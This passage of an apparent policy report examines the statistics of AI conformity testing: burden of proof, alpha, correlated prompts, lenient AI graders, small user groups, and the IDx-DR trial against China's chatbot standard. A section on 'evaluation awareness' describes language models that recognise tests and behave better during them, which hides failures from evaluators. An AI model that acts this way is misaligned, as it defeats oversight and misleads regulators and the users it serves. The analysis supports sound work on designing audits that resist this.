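A presumption of conformity would strengthen the provider's position. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard on accuracy, a provider that follows it no longer has to explain why its method is good enough, only to show that it followed the standard. The authority would have to show that the provider did not follow it, that the standard doesn't cover the problem, or that the system is dangerous anyway. By choosing the standard's wording, the standards committee would in effect decide who loses when data are thin. The provider with 2 errors in 59 calls would get the presumption if the standard accepts a measured rate below the threshold, as the ISO/IEC draft does, but not if it requires an upper bound below the threshold.

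Authorities could borrow the two steps of *Castaneda*. Suppose an official draws 200 recent calls at random and independent experts find 18 errors. A system at the 5% threshold would make 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the result is 2.6 standard deviations above that average. The authority could treat this as a prima facie case and require the provider either to explain the result, for example by showing that a telephone fault had garbled the calls that week, or to pass a fresh test. If the provider did neither, the authority could withdraw the system without finding out why it failed.

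### What this means for alpha

The burden of proof determines the null hypothesis, and therefore whether alpha limits false approvals or wrongful withdrawals. The law can assign the burden clearly without specifying alpha, as the AI Act does.

The "more likely than not" standard doesn't determine a significance level, because the alpha that matches it changes with the share of bad applicants. None of these cases makes 5% a legal requirement either. A legislature could choose 1% for software that sorts emergency calls and 10% for software that marks practice exams, and a court would have no statistical ground to object to either. An agency that sets the figure itself would need to justify it by the harm from approving a bad product and the harm from refusing a good one, since scientific convention is a weak reason for either decision.

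The law also doesn't require the same alpha at every stage. A few credible reports can justify an investigation, as they did with Zicam, while withdrawing a system that hospitals or control rooms depend on may require much stronger evidence. But if approval and withdrawal both use an alpha of 5%, with the burden of proof on the applicant before the sale and on the authority afterwards, a system with 10 failures in 181 calls could be refused approval, yet the authority could not withdraw it if it were already on sale. Under self-assessment, such a system can be on sale before the authority first sees the data, so the provider benefits from avoiding an approval test it would have failed.

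## Whether a test sample can stand for real use

Whichever side has the burden of proof, it can rely on test results only if the test cases resemble real use. An alpha of 5% limits false approvals to 5% only if the cases come from the same mix as real use and are independent of each other. Nessler and colleagues require a random sample because it meets both conditions, but many AI evaluations don't use one. Developers write test prompts from templates, have another model grade the answers, and test systems that may detect that they are being tested.

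### Cases that fail together

When twenty people report the same motorway crash, a system that misjudges one of their calls will probably misjudge most of them. The same happens with test prompts that a developer makes by filling in a template, such as "my father has chest pain" and "my aunt has chest pain". Testing on such similar cases gives much less information than testing on the same number of unrelated ones.

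Survey statisticians have a formula for this, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work of 1965:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ),

where n is the number of cases, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation within a group. If ρ is 0, prompts from the same template fail independently. If it is 1, they all fail or all succeed together. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 prompts from 50 templates, with a correlation of 0.3. Each template has 20 prompts, so the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the 1,000 prompts count as about 149.

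With 1,000 independent cases, a threshold of 5% and an alpha of 5%, a system can fail at most 38 cases and still pass. If the cases come from these templates instead, a system that fails exactly 5% of the time would stay within that limit more than a quarter of the time, because doing well on a few templates by chance can lower its count by dozens of failures.

Writing more prompts from the same 50 templates hardly helps. If results from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, even a million prompts would count as no more than 167 independent ones (50 divided by 0.3). But 1,000 prompts spread evenly over 500 templates would count as 769. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore pay for new templates, or for calls about different incidents.

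The effect is large in real evaluations. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name individual people, collected 2,400 responses, about 20 per prompt. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the responses carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between related questions. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, applied them to a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was three times what the usual calculation gave, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

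Clustered standard errors are less useful for approval tests with few failures. If nothing fails, they are zero, like the width of the textbook interval. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that it is also wrong to put the effective sample size into the exact bound, because that number describes only how much results vary. If the 50 templates really gave 149 independent cases, a system at the threshold would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a run with no failures. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate and puts the chance at about 1 in 2 million. Kaur would have developers publish both the exact bound for the actual count and a second bound from a model of this kind.

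The rules also have to define what counts as one case. In 2023 Anthropic tested its model Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful answer. Kaur points out that users receive individual answers, but nobody can calculate the share of harmful answers from these figures. An expert who tries a hundred attacks, each adapted to the last reply, has likewise completed only one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or without any memory of the first.

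A regulator needs to know how accurate a system is on the wider population of questions similar to those in its benchmark, because callers won't repeat the benchmark. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates this from accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Estimates for the wider population need wider error bars, because the tester might have drawn other questions. A provider could still object that its benchmark is the whole test and leaves nothing to generalise, but that would justify only a claim about accuracy on the benchmark itself.

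### Errors by automated graders

Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model to grade the answers. Suppose the grader misses half of all failures and wrongly flags 1% of correct answers. If a system fails 6% of the time, its measured failure rate will be about 3.9% (3% from real failures and 0.94% from correct answers wrongly flagged), so it will appear to meet a 5% threshold.

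The remedy is to check the automated grader against people. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the EU, tells evaluators to validate automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample and to report the uncertainty in their results. It also suggests prediction-powered inference, which uses the human grades to correct the automated ones. For example, the grader might mark 10,000 calls and report a failure rate of 3.9%. Experts regrade a random 500 and find 15 failures the grader missed and 5 it wrongly reported. The grader undercounted by 10 failures in 500 calls, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 5.9%. Because the correction comes from only 500 calls, that rate could easily be 1.7 points too high or too low.

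Having the same grader rate an item again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on the main test set, ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings. Adding a different grader helps more. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge the safety of 141 answers, and their disagreements over particular answers accounted for 44% of the total variation in the results. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the right value only 80% of the time. Using three graders and three versions of the grading instructions halved the standard error, at nine times the cost.

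Those graders mostly disagreed about which answers were safe, and such disagreements partly average out over more cases. But if a grader is consistently too lenient, marking more cases won't correct the error. Several graders may also miss the same problems, so their agreement can't replace the human check.

### When use differs from its description

A test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in a different kind of use. Kaur argues that the system may fail mainly on inputs that are rare in the test and common in practice. She compared two well-known collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. But her comparison covers ordinary users, and people who attack a system may write much more like the test prompts. Researchers at Princeton University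 tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and told NIST that their findings fit a growing number of reports of AI agents doing worse in deployment than on benchmarks.

If the kinds of use are known, deVadoss gives a bound on how much error a wrong description of that use can cause. Suppose a provider declares the following mix of emergency calls, but the control room receives a different one.

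| Kind of call | Failure rate | Declared share | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line | 2% | 80% | 55% |
| Noisy line | 6% | 15% | 20% |
| Through an interpreter | 12% | 5% | 25% |

The system fails 3.1% of the time on the declared mix and 5.3% on the real one. deVadoss measures the distance between the two mixes as half the sum of the differences in shares, which is the proportion of calls that would have to change kind to turn one into the other. Here it is 25%. The bound is

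error in the failure rate ≤ distance × (highest failure rate − lowest failure rate),

or 25% × 10 points = 2.5 points, slightly more than the actual error of 2.2. It holds only if each kind of call keeps its failure rate and the list covers every kind. If the real mix includes calls that nobody tested, their failure rate could be anything up to 100%.

Providers have a reason to describe their use favourably, since a mix with more clear calls is easier to pass. deVadoss would therefore charge them a penalty based on the real calls. For each call, the provider pays an amount λ multiplied by

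Σ (declared share of each kind − 1 for the kind that occurred, or 0 for the others)².

On average, this charge is lowest when the declared shares equal the real ones. The false declaration in the table would raise the average charge by 0.105 · λ compared with a true one. If λ is ten times the value of approval, that increase exceeds the value of approval, so the false declaration can't be profitable.

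No finite penalty ensures complete honesty, because for a very small exaggeration the gain is larger than the charge. The penalty instead limits the failure rate that a provider can hide:

hidden failure rate ≤ ½ · (highest rate − lowest rate) · √(number of kinds · value of approval / λ).

In the example this comes to 2.7 percentage points, and halving it would require a penalty four times as large. deVadoss got better results in a simulation of 500 deployments. Without a penalty, false declarations raised the chance that an unacceptable system was approved from 0.2% to 46%. With λ at five times the value of approval, the chance was 1.2%, and at ten times it was back to 0.2%.

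As written, though, the penalty would also ruin honest providers. No single call can match a mix of three kinds, so if λ were ten times the value of approval, even a provider that declared the exact shares would pay about six times that value. A regulator could avoid this by charging only for the squared differences between the declared shares and the shares it later observes, which keeps the same incentive. Either way, the regulator needs access to records of real traffic.

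Use can also change even when everyone has been honest. For example, a control room may take over a district where many callers need interpreters. If the provider kept separate results for each kind of call, it can at least recalculate the overall rate for the new mix before deciding what to retest. deVadoss does not resolve the case where the system itself changes the calls it receives, for instance because callers learn which words bring an ambulance sooner.

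### Small groups of users

An overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose deaf people using a text relay make 1% of calls. A random sample of 400 calls will include about four relay calls. Even if the system fails on 15% of relay calls, it has a 52% chance of handling all four correctly.

deVadoss calculated what happens when such a group has a failure rate of 15% and everyone else has 2%. The overall rate is 2.13%. His plan with 400 cases and at most 11 failures approves the system 85% of the time, and a similar plan with 1,600 cases approves it almost always. The larger sample is a better measurement of the overall rate, which is indeed acceptable, but the overall rate is the wrong figure for relay users.

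A guarantee for the group needs a test of the group. If that test takes 181 relay calls, and relay calls are 1 in 100, the tester has to draw about 18,100 calls to find them. In general:

total sample = sample the group needs / the group's share of use.

deVadoss wants an acceptable system to pass the group's test 80% of the time at an alpha of 2.5%. That takes 312 cases from the group and therefore 31,200 in all.

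Testers can often avoid most of this cost. If the telephone system marks relay calls, they can draw 181 of those and pay experts to classify only them. They then weight these calls at their true share of 1% when calculating the overall failure rate. This doesn't work for a group that nobody can recognise without expert help, such as people whose heart attacks have unusual symptoms. Experts may have to examine thousands of other calls to find enough from that group.

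The regulator also has to name the groups in advance, since a provider that chooses them afterwards can leave out the ones that did badly. Each added group makes the test harder for good systems to pass. A system that fails 1% of the time in each of 20 groups would pass all 20 tests of 181 calls only about 48% of the time. A regulator that wants guarantees for many groups must require larger samples for each group, or admit that some of its guarantees cover only the average user.

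### Changes in wording

Language models can respond differently to two requests that mean the same thing. Levy and Perl cite a 2025 study by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes in the form of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. Messing cites a 2024 result in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and a 2026 result in which changes that didn't alter the meaning accounted for up to half of the variation in performance. The effect depends heavily on the test. In Messing's own analysis of a multiple-choice exam, the wording of the instructions explained only 0.5% of the variation.

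Wording is mainly a problem when testers write the cases, because a random sample of real calls already contains the callers' own words. Suppose a medical chatbot fails on 3% of questions in the testers' careful English and on 6% in the language patients really use. A test with ten thousand careful questions would measure the 3% precisely but miss the 6%. Testers should draw the wording at random too, ideally from real messages, so that each case has both a new question and new wording. Kaur also recommends reporting how results differ between versions of the same request, including translations and role-play.

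Developers can also choose test wording that raises a score without improving the system. In Messing's simulation, a developer gained 0.26 points on a five-point scale by trying ten configurations and reporting the best. Before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions on a public leaderboard and published only the best result. A regulator can prevent this by choosing the wording and keeping it secret until the developer has submitted a fixed system.

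### Systems that recognise a test

Some language models now detect when they are being evaluated, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Test questions may be unusually tidy, or may describe an office where every file relates to the same opportunity to misbehave. A model that behaves better when it detects such signs will have a lower failure rate in the test than in use.

Developers' system cards, which describe a model's abilities and tests, report signs that models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider its evaluation awareness when interpreting the results. According to the publication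 Transformer, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor's did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

Counting the times a model says it is being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to report such remarks, but stresses that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic has tried to measure this unstated awareness in its Claude Mythos Preview model, and to suppress the model's internal representations of it. That requires access to the model's internals, which an outside tester may not have.

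A short formula shows how the failure rate escapes alpha. If a system fails at rate p in real use, recognises a test case with probability d, and avoids a fraction ε of its failures when it does, then its failure rate in the test is

p · (1 − d · ε).

The test controls false approvals for this lower failure rate. deVadoss assumed that a system avoids 60% of its failures on the cases it recognises, and calculated how often such a system would pass his 400-case test, which has a 5% threshold.

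| True failure rate | Passes if it recognises no cases | Passes if it recognises half | Passes if it recognises all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 74% |
| 8% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 37% |
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12% |

Nobody knows the right values of d and ε for a real model. Both may well be zero for a simple program that sorts emergency calls, but the provider of a system built on a recent language model can't assume they are zero.

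Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training models on them, but a model can still recognise an unfamiliar question as part of a test. This limit applies to the programme NIST announced in July 2026, which tests models on data their developers can't see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. Testers can check how often a test catches a fault by running it on a model they know has that fault. As Kaur notes, this check makes the test look more reliable than it is if the model with the known fault behaves naturally and the one under examination recognises the test.

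### A secret audit of real traffic

deVadoss proposes taking the test cases from real traffic, so that there is nothing to recognise. Before the audit period begins, the auditor randomly selects, say, 400 of the next 100,000 calls by their position in the queue. The auditor then publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code computed from the list of positions. Nobody can work out the list from the code, and the auditor can't later change the list without the code ceasing to match. The system handles all 100,000 calls as usual. Afterwards, experts judge the 400, and the auditor reveals the list so that anyone can check it.

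The system can't distinguish the audited calls from the rest, so it can't treat them differently. Its failure rate on the 400 audited calls is an unbiased estimate of its rate on all 100,000, and alpha again limits false approvals. In deVadoss's calculation, a system that fails 6% of the time passes this audit 0.2% of the time, however good it is at recognising artificial tests. The audit also avoids misdescribed use and unnatural wording, because the calls are real. Regulators can use the same 400 results to grade an evaluator who predicted the failure rate before release.

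The main drawback is that the system must handle real traffic before anyone knows whether it is good enough. A silent trial would supply that traffic safely, provided the system can't detect that the dispatchers are ignoring its answers. Otherwise the audit must happen during limited, supervised use. Experts must also listen to recordings of people in distress who never agreed to take part in a test, so the law has to permit this and protect the recordings.

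Someone must also be able to judge afterwards whether each decision was right, which is possible for most emergency calls but hardly possible for rejected loan applications. The judges must be independent of the provider, because a provider that controlled them could record failures as successes, and deVadoss has no statistical remedy for that. The system must also be unable to detect what the judges are doing while it is still making decisions, for example which recordings they open.

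The guarantee covers only the traffic the auditor sampled from. A system with information that audits took place only in its first month could behave well for that month and worse afterward. Regulators would need to repeat the audit at times the provider can't predict and split the error budget across the audits.

### What more data can cure

Collecting more data can make up for a small sample, a small group or correlated cases, provided the new data include new cases from that group or new incidents and templates. It can't correct a failure rate that is systematically lower in the test than in use because the grader is lenient, the mix of cases is easier, the wording is more careful or the system recognises the test.

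| Cases | Failures allowed | Passes if the test measures 6% | Passes if the test measures only 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 | 4 | 1.4% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 0.1% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 463 | Almost never | Over 99% |

A larger sample makes this system less likely to pass a fair test but almost certain to pass the biased one. The narrow confidence interval then makes the false approval look well supported.

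A regulator that can put an upper limit on the bias can still use the test by lowering the threshold. If the real mix of calls may differ enough from the declared one to add 2.5 percentage points to the failure rate, the test has to show a rate below 2.5% to support a claim of less than 5% in use. The minimum number of clean cases then rises from 59 to 119, which most providers could afford. Nobody can yet set such a limit for evaluation awareness, so a regulator that suspects it should pay for an audit of real traffic before a larger artificial test.

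## What happened where regulators fixed the numbers

Two regimes have set fixed pass marks for AI, though a regulator might doubt that such marks can work, even with a fair sample, because the systems vary so much and people use them in unexpected ways. In the United States, the FDA helped the maker of IDx-DR, software that looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, set statistical criteria for its trial. In China, a national standard sets pass rates for chatbots and other generative AI services.

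### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. The AI software IDx-DR lets an ordinary doctor's practice do the check. Staff photograph both eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to work without a doctor's review.

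*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision. The researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Practice staff with four hours of training took the photographs for the software. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and expert readers in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's answers. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept IDx from accessing the software or its results until the data were final.

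The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease that the software flags, and specificity, the share of people without it that the software clears. Each had a null value, which the trial had to rule out, and a higher target.

| | Null value | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

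The software had to beat the null values for both sensitivity and specificity, each at an alpha of 2.5%, the usual level for a drug trial. The lower bound at that alpha is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. That bound is above the null value for both measures, but above the target only for specificity.

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its targets, but this is true only of the measured rates. The system found 173 of the 198 people with the disease. One whose true sensitivity was exactly 85% would do at least that well about 20% of the time, so the trial is weak evidence that the true figure is above 85%, though very strong evidence that it is above 75%.

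The target mattered mainly for planning the trial. The researchers calculated that they needed 149 people with the disease to give a system with 85% sensitivity at least an 85% chance of passing. The failure threshold was therefore 25% of cases missed, while a system that missed 15% was supposed to pass. By an exact binomial test, finding 161 of the 198 cases (81.3%) would have been enough to reject the null value of 75% sensitivity. A system that misses one patient in five on average would find at least that many about 36% of the time.

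Proving a sensitivity above 85% would have been much harder. The software would have had to detect 179 of the 198 patients with the disease. If its true sensitivity is 87.2%, a trial would need about 2,000 such patients to have an 80% chance of proving that it exceeds 85%.

A null value of 75% may still be reasonable. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases identified by the same grading standard. Many of the patients IDx-DR would check would otherwise go unexamined. But doctors deciding whether to rely on the software should know that the trial ruled out a sensitivity of 75% but did not rule out one of 84%.

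### Patients outside the main result

The main result leaves out 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial. The readers in Wisconsin had no complete grading for 40 of them, so Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. This result is still above the null value, but the whole interval is below the target. Few developers publish a calculation so unfavourable to their own product, and regulators could reasonably require one whenever cases drop out of a test.

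For the other 33, the software could not give a result because the photographs weren't good enough. Ten of these people had the disease. If a practice refers such patients to a specialist, the ten are not missed. If the practice sends them home, the software has found 173 of the 208 people with the disease, or 83.2%. The failure rate therefore depends partly on what the practice does when the software gives no result.

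The published sensitivity also depends on the mix of patients. To find enough people with the disease, the researchers recruited some patients with especially high blood sugar, who provided 101 of the 198 cases. They corrected the specificity for this but not the sensitivity. The software caught 37 of the 38 cases that threatened the patient's sight and 136 of the 160 milder ones, or exactly 85%. A practice with a smaller share of severe cases should therefore expect a sensitivity slightly below the published figure.

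There was no separate sensitivity threshold for severe cases, although missing one does the most harm. The trial had only 38 of them, so the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 86.2% to 99.9%, and the trial can't rule out that the software misses one in eight.

The software's sensitivity was about 87% in real practices, down from the 97% that an almost identical version had reached on a laboratory data set. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to better reference pictures, inexperienced photographers and a less selected group of patients. A regulator who had accepted the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3% of cases instead of about 13%.

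The definition of disease can matter even more. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, describes a test of IDx-DR 2.0 on images from a diabetes care system. Three specialists graded the images by two sets of criteria. The software's sensitivity was 91% by one set and 68% by the other, so it could pass or fail a 75% threshold depending on the criteria used. Regulators therefore have to specify the grading standard as well as the percentage.

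### What the FDA asks of AI devices now

Not every AI device has had a trial like IDx-DR's. Medical Device Network reported that developers have evaluated many of the AI devices on the US market mainly on past records or fixed benchmarks. In 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to detect changes in performance after release, noting that such tests can establish a baseline but don't predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) recounts how the agency built its frameworks for devices that stay the same.

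It is unclear how many recent clearances disclose enough for an outsider to check the statistics. Anyone can recalculate the IDx-DR result, because its developers published the null values, the counts and the analysis plan. A summary that gives only a sensitivity of 87% could be based on 1,500 patients with the disease or on 15. If the device detected the disease in 13 of 15 patients, the exact one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its sensitivity would be 64%.

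In August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, such as a chatbot that advises patients on their symptoms. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the agency expects. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The FDA is considering whether to assess these devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, as Axios first reported in *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Developers would start with benchmarks of medical knowledge, safety and performance across groups of patients, then confirm the results in more realistic settings. For example, they could run the device on past patient records, let it work silently alongside doctors, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its answers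 to real cases, or carry out a full clinical study. How much testing a device needs would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on a poison ivy rash would count as low risk, and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain as high risk.

These proposals contain no failure threshold, alpha or sample size. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA doesn't seem to want a separate standard of evidence for generative devices, but it hasn't described how closely it would examine devices at each level of risk. Developers would have to set their acceptance criteria before testing. In the commentary *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the regulatory expert Lenz objects that the FDA doesn't discuss how developers should arrive at those criteria, and argues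 that this question should come first.

### Too many possible inputs

For software with a limited range of inputs, developers have traditionally tested a representative sample. The FDA says it is moving away from this approach for generative devices because their range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

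The number of possible inputs doesn't affect the exact statistical bound, which depends only on the number of cases tested and the number of failures. If 59 randomly drawn questions produce no failures, the upper bound is 4.95% whether patients could ask a thousand different questions or a trillion. Opinion pollsters rely on the same fact when they question about as many people in a large country as in a small one.

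The FDA is right that sampling is harder for these devices, but not for the reasons it gives. Before release, nobody has a list of the questions patients will ask from which to draw a random sample. A conversation may take twenty turns and still counts as only one case. Experts may also disagree about whether an answer was acceptable. A silent trial, which the agency has proposed, would help with the first problem by supplying real questions.

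For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the AI's answers with those of clinicians. Digital Health Insights quotes the agency's proposal to use a panel whose consensus reflects the applicable standard of care. The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the FDA also mentions "a median clinician in practice" as an alternative.

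The median clinician's performance would make a useful threshold because it reflects the care patients get now, but comparing a device with it still requires a confidence bound. Suppose the median doctor gives an unacceptable answer to 6% of questions and the device to 25 of 500, or 5%. At an alpha of 5%, the upper bound on the device's rate is 6.9%, so the test hasn't shown that the device is better. The FDA concedes that some of these studies may lack the statistical power usual in tests of effectiveness, and asks how developers should choose sample sizes.

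The comparison with medical exams is weaker. Examiners can learn a lot about a doctor from a few hundred questions, because someone who can treat one patient with pneumonia can usually treat the next. Nessler and colleagues warned that a trained system may handle one case correctly and fail on a similar one. Its exam therefore needs many versions of each question, and a good score in one field is poor evidence of how it will perform in another.

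The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, much as the UK commission proposed. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports the trade because trials can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Lenz points out that the FDA has offered similar trades in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make them.

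Developers can also design a generative device so that the important part is easy to test. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which Innolitics describes as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician. Testers can count how often such a device departs from its protocol, much as they counted IDx-DR's wrong answers.

### China's question banks

China already applies fixed numbers to generative AI. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025. It grew out of a 2024 technical document, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. The standard mainly targets services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people,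 and it supports the procedure for registering them with the authorities. It comes close to supplying a measurable definition of acceptable risk, which Levy and Perl did not find in China's rules.

An appendix lists 31 types of risk. Seventeen concern political and social content or discrimination, such as inciting separatism, promoting violence or discriminating by age. The other fourteen include infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets, defaming people and endangering someone's health. An answer fails if it contains any of them.

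A second appendix describes reference methods for the test. The question bank must have at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the seventeen types and 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130, so whoever builds the bank can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. The bank must also cover every language and medium the service offers, and its owner must update it at least monthly.

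| Test | Questions drawn at random | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Content, judged by people | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the 31 risks |
| Content, judged by keywords and classifiers | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the service should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

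A service has to pass all four tests. A chatbot that declined to answer anything would produce no risky content and pass the first three, so the fourth checks whether it answers harmless questions about sensitive subjects, including China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Under a similar safeguard in the FDA's discussion paper, a medical chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department would also count as doing harm.

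### One hundred failures in a thousand

With 1,000 questions, a service passes a content check if it has no more than 100 failures. This rule compares the measured rate with the 10% threshold and leaves no margin for chance. A service with a true failure rate of 10% has a 52.7% chance of passing. To hold that chance to 5%, the standard would have to allow at most 84 failures, which gives 4.85%, because 85 would give 6.07%.

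| True failure rate | Passes with up to 100 failures | Passes with up to 84 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Over 99.9% | 96% |
| 8% | 99% | 70% |
| 9% | 88% | 27% |
| 10% | 52.7% | 4.85% |
| 11% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 12% | 2.7% | Under 0.1% |

The Chinese rule is better than the 52.7% suggests, because the sample is large enough that a service failing 12% of the time rarely passes. The rule is equivalent to testing, at a 5% significance level, whether the failure rate is below 11.7%. The Chinese standard never mentions confidence, but its minimum sample size, which the ISO/IEC draft lacks, limits how much a provider can gain from luck.

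The refusal tests are less precise because they need only 300 questions. A service that wrongly answers exactly 5% of the questions it should refuse would pass about 57% of the time. Limiting that chance to 5% would mean allowing 8 mistakes instead of 15.

Requiring two content checks makes passing by luck harder. If the checks used separate questions and every answer were graded correctly, a service with a 10% failure rate would pass both only 28% of the time. But both draw from the same bank, which may hold only 2,000 questions, so many questions will appear in both. And if the keywords and classifiers miss half of the risky answers, the same service will pass the second check almost every time.

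The clauses on this test don't limit the number of attempts either. A provider whose service fails 10% of the time could draw another 1,000 questions after failing a check. With two attempts, it would pass a single check about 78% of the time. It would have to pay people to judge the new answers, but that costs little compared with developing a model.

### What the 90% measures

The standard's 10% limit on risky answers applies to test questions chosen to expose risks, whereas most users ask about homework, recipes or code. The failure rate in ordinary use may be far below 10%, but nobody can calculate it from the test, because the questions aren't a random sample of what users ask.

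The randomly drawn sample represents only the question bank it came from. A provider that cared only about those 2,000 questions could ask them all, and the only sampling error left would be variation between repeated answers. A different bank built by the same rules might contain easier questions and give a much better result. The calculated alpha of 4.85% for 84 failures would therefore be valid, at most, for one particular bank.

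Providers may also train their models on the test questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to make a model safer and then testing it again, and the clauses on the assessment don't require a separate bank that the developers have never seen. Monthly updates to the bank help, but the standard doesn't specify how many questions must be new.

A single pass rate also doesn't show where the failures are. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 20 about endangering someone's health, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten. A service could fail all ten and still pass with up to 90 failures elsewhere. The standard gives an answer that endangers someone's health the same weight as one that reveals a trade secret. It calls for stronger safeguards in services such as medical information and psychological counselling, but keeps the same 90% pass mark for them.

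Most services don't have to meet a numerical threshold for accuracy. Grossly inaccurate content counts as a failure only in specific services with higher safety requirements, such as those providing medical or financial information. For an ordinary chatbot, evaluators check whether the provider has taken technical measures to improve accuracy, but they don't measure how often its answers are wrong. A chatbot could therefore invent facts in a third of its answers and still pass, as long as the inventions didn't fall under one of the other risks.

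The standard is stricter about training data than about answers. People must check at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and find at least 96% of them free of illegal or harmful content. A separate check by keywords and classifiers must cover at least 10% of the data and find at least 98% of it acceptable. With 4,000 items, the manual check is equivalent to testing, at the 5% significance level, whether less than about 4.5% of the data is illegal or harmful, so chance has little effect on the result. Clean training data still don't show how the finished model will behave, as Nessler and colleagues argued about Europe's rules.

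Providers apply the standard to their own services, and government departments and outside evaluators can use it as a reference. Little seems to be public about the results, such as how many services failed or by how much. According to an introductory note to the English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. The standard shows that a government can set numerical requirements for generative AI, but there is much less evidence that these requirements have kept unsafe services off the market.

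### The two regimes compared

| | IDx-DR trial | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The developers, with advice from the FDA, for one product | The standards authorities, for all services |
| Who draws the sample | Ten medical practices enrol patients under an outside research firm | The provider or an evaluator draws from a bank of written questions |
| Chance of passing at the threshold | At most 2.5% for each measure | 52.7% for each content check |
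| What the numbers leave out | A separate limit for the most severe cases, patients with symptoms, and changes after the trial | Ordinary use, most factual errors, and differences between the 31 risks |

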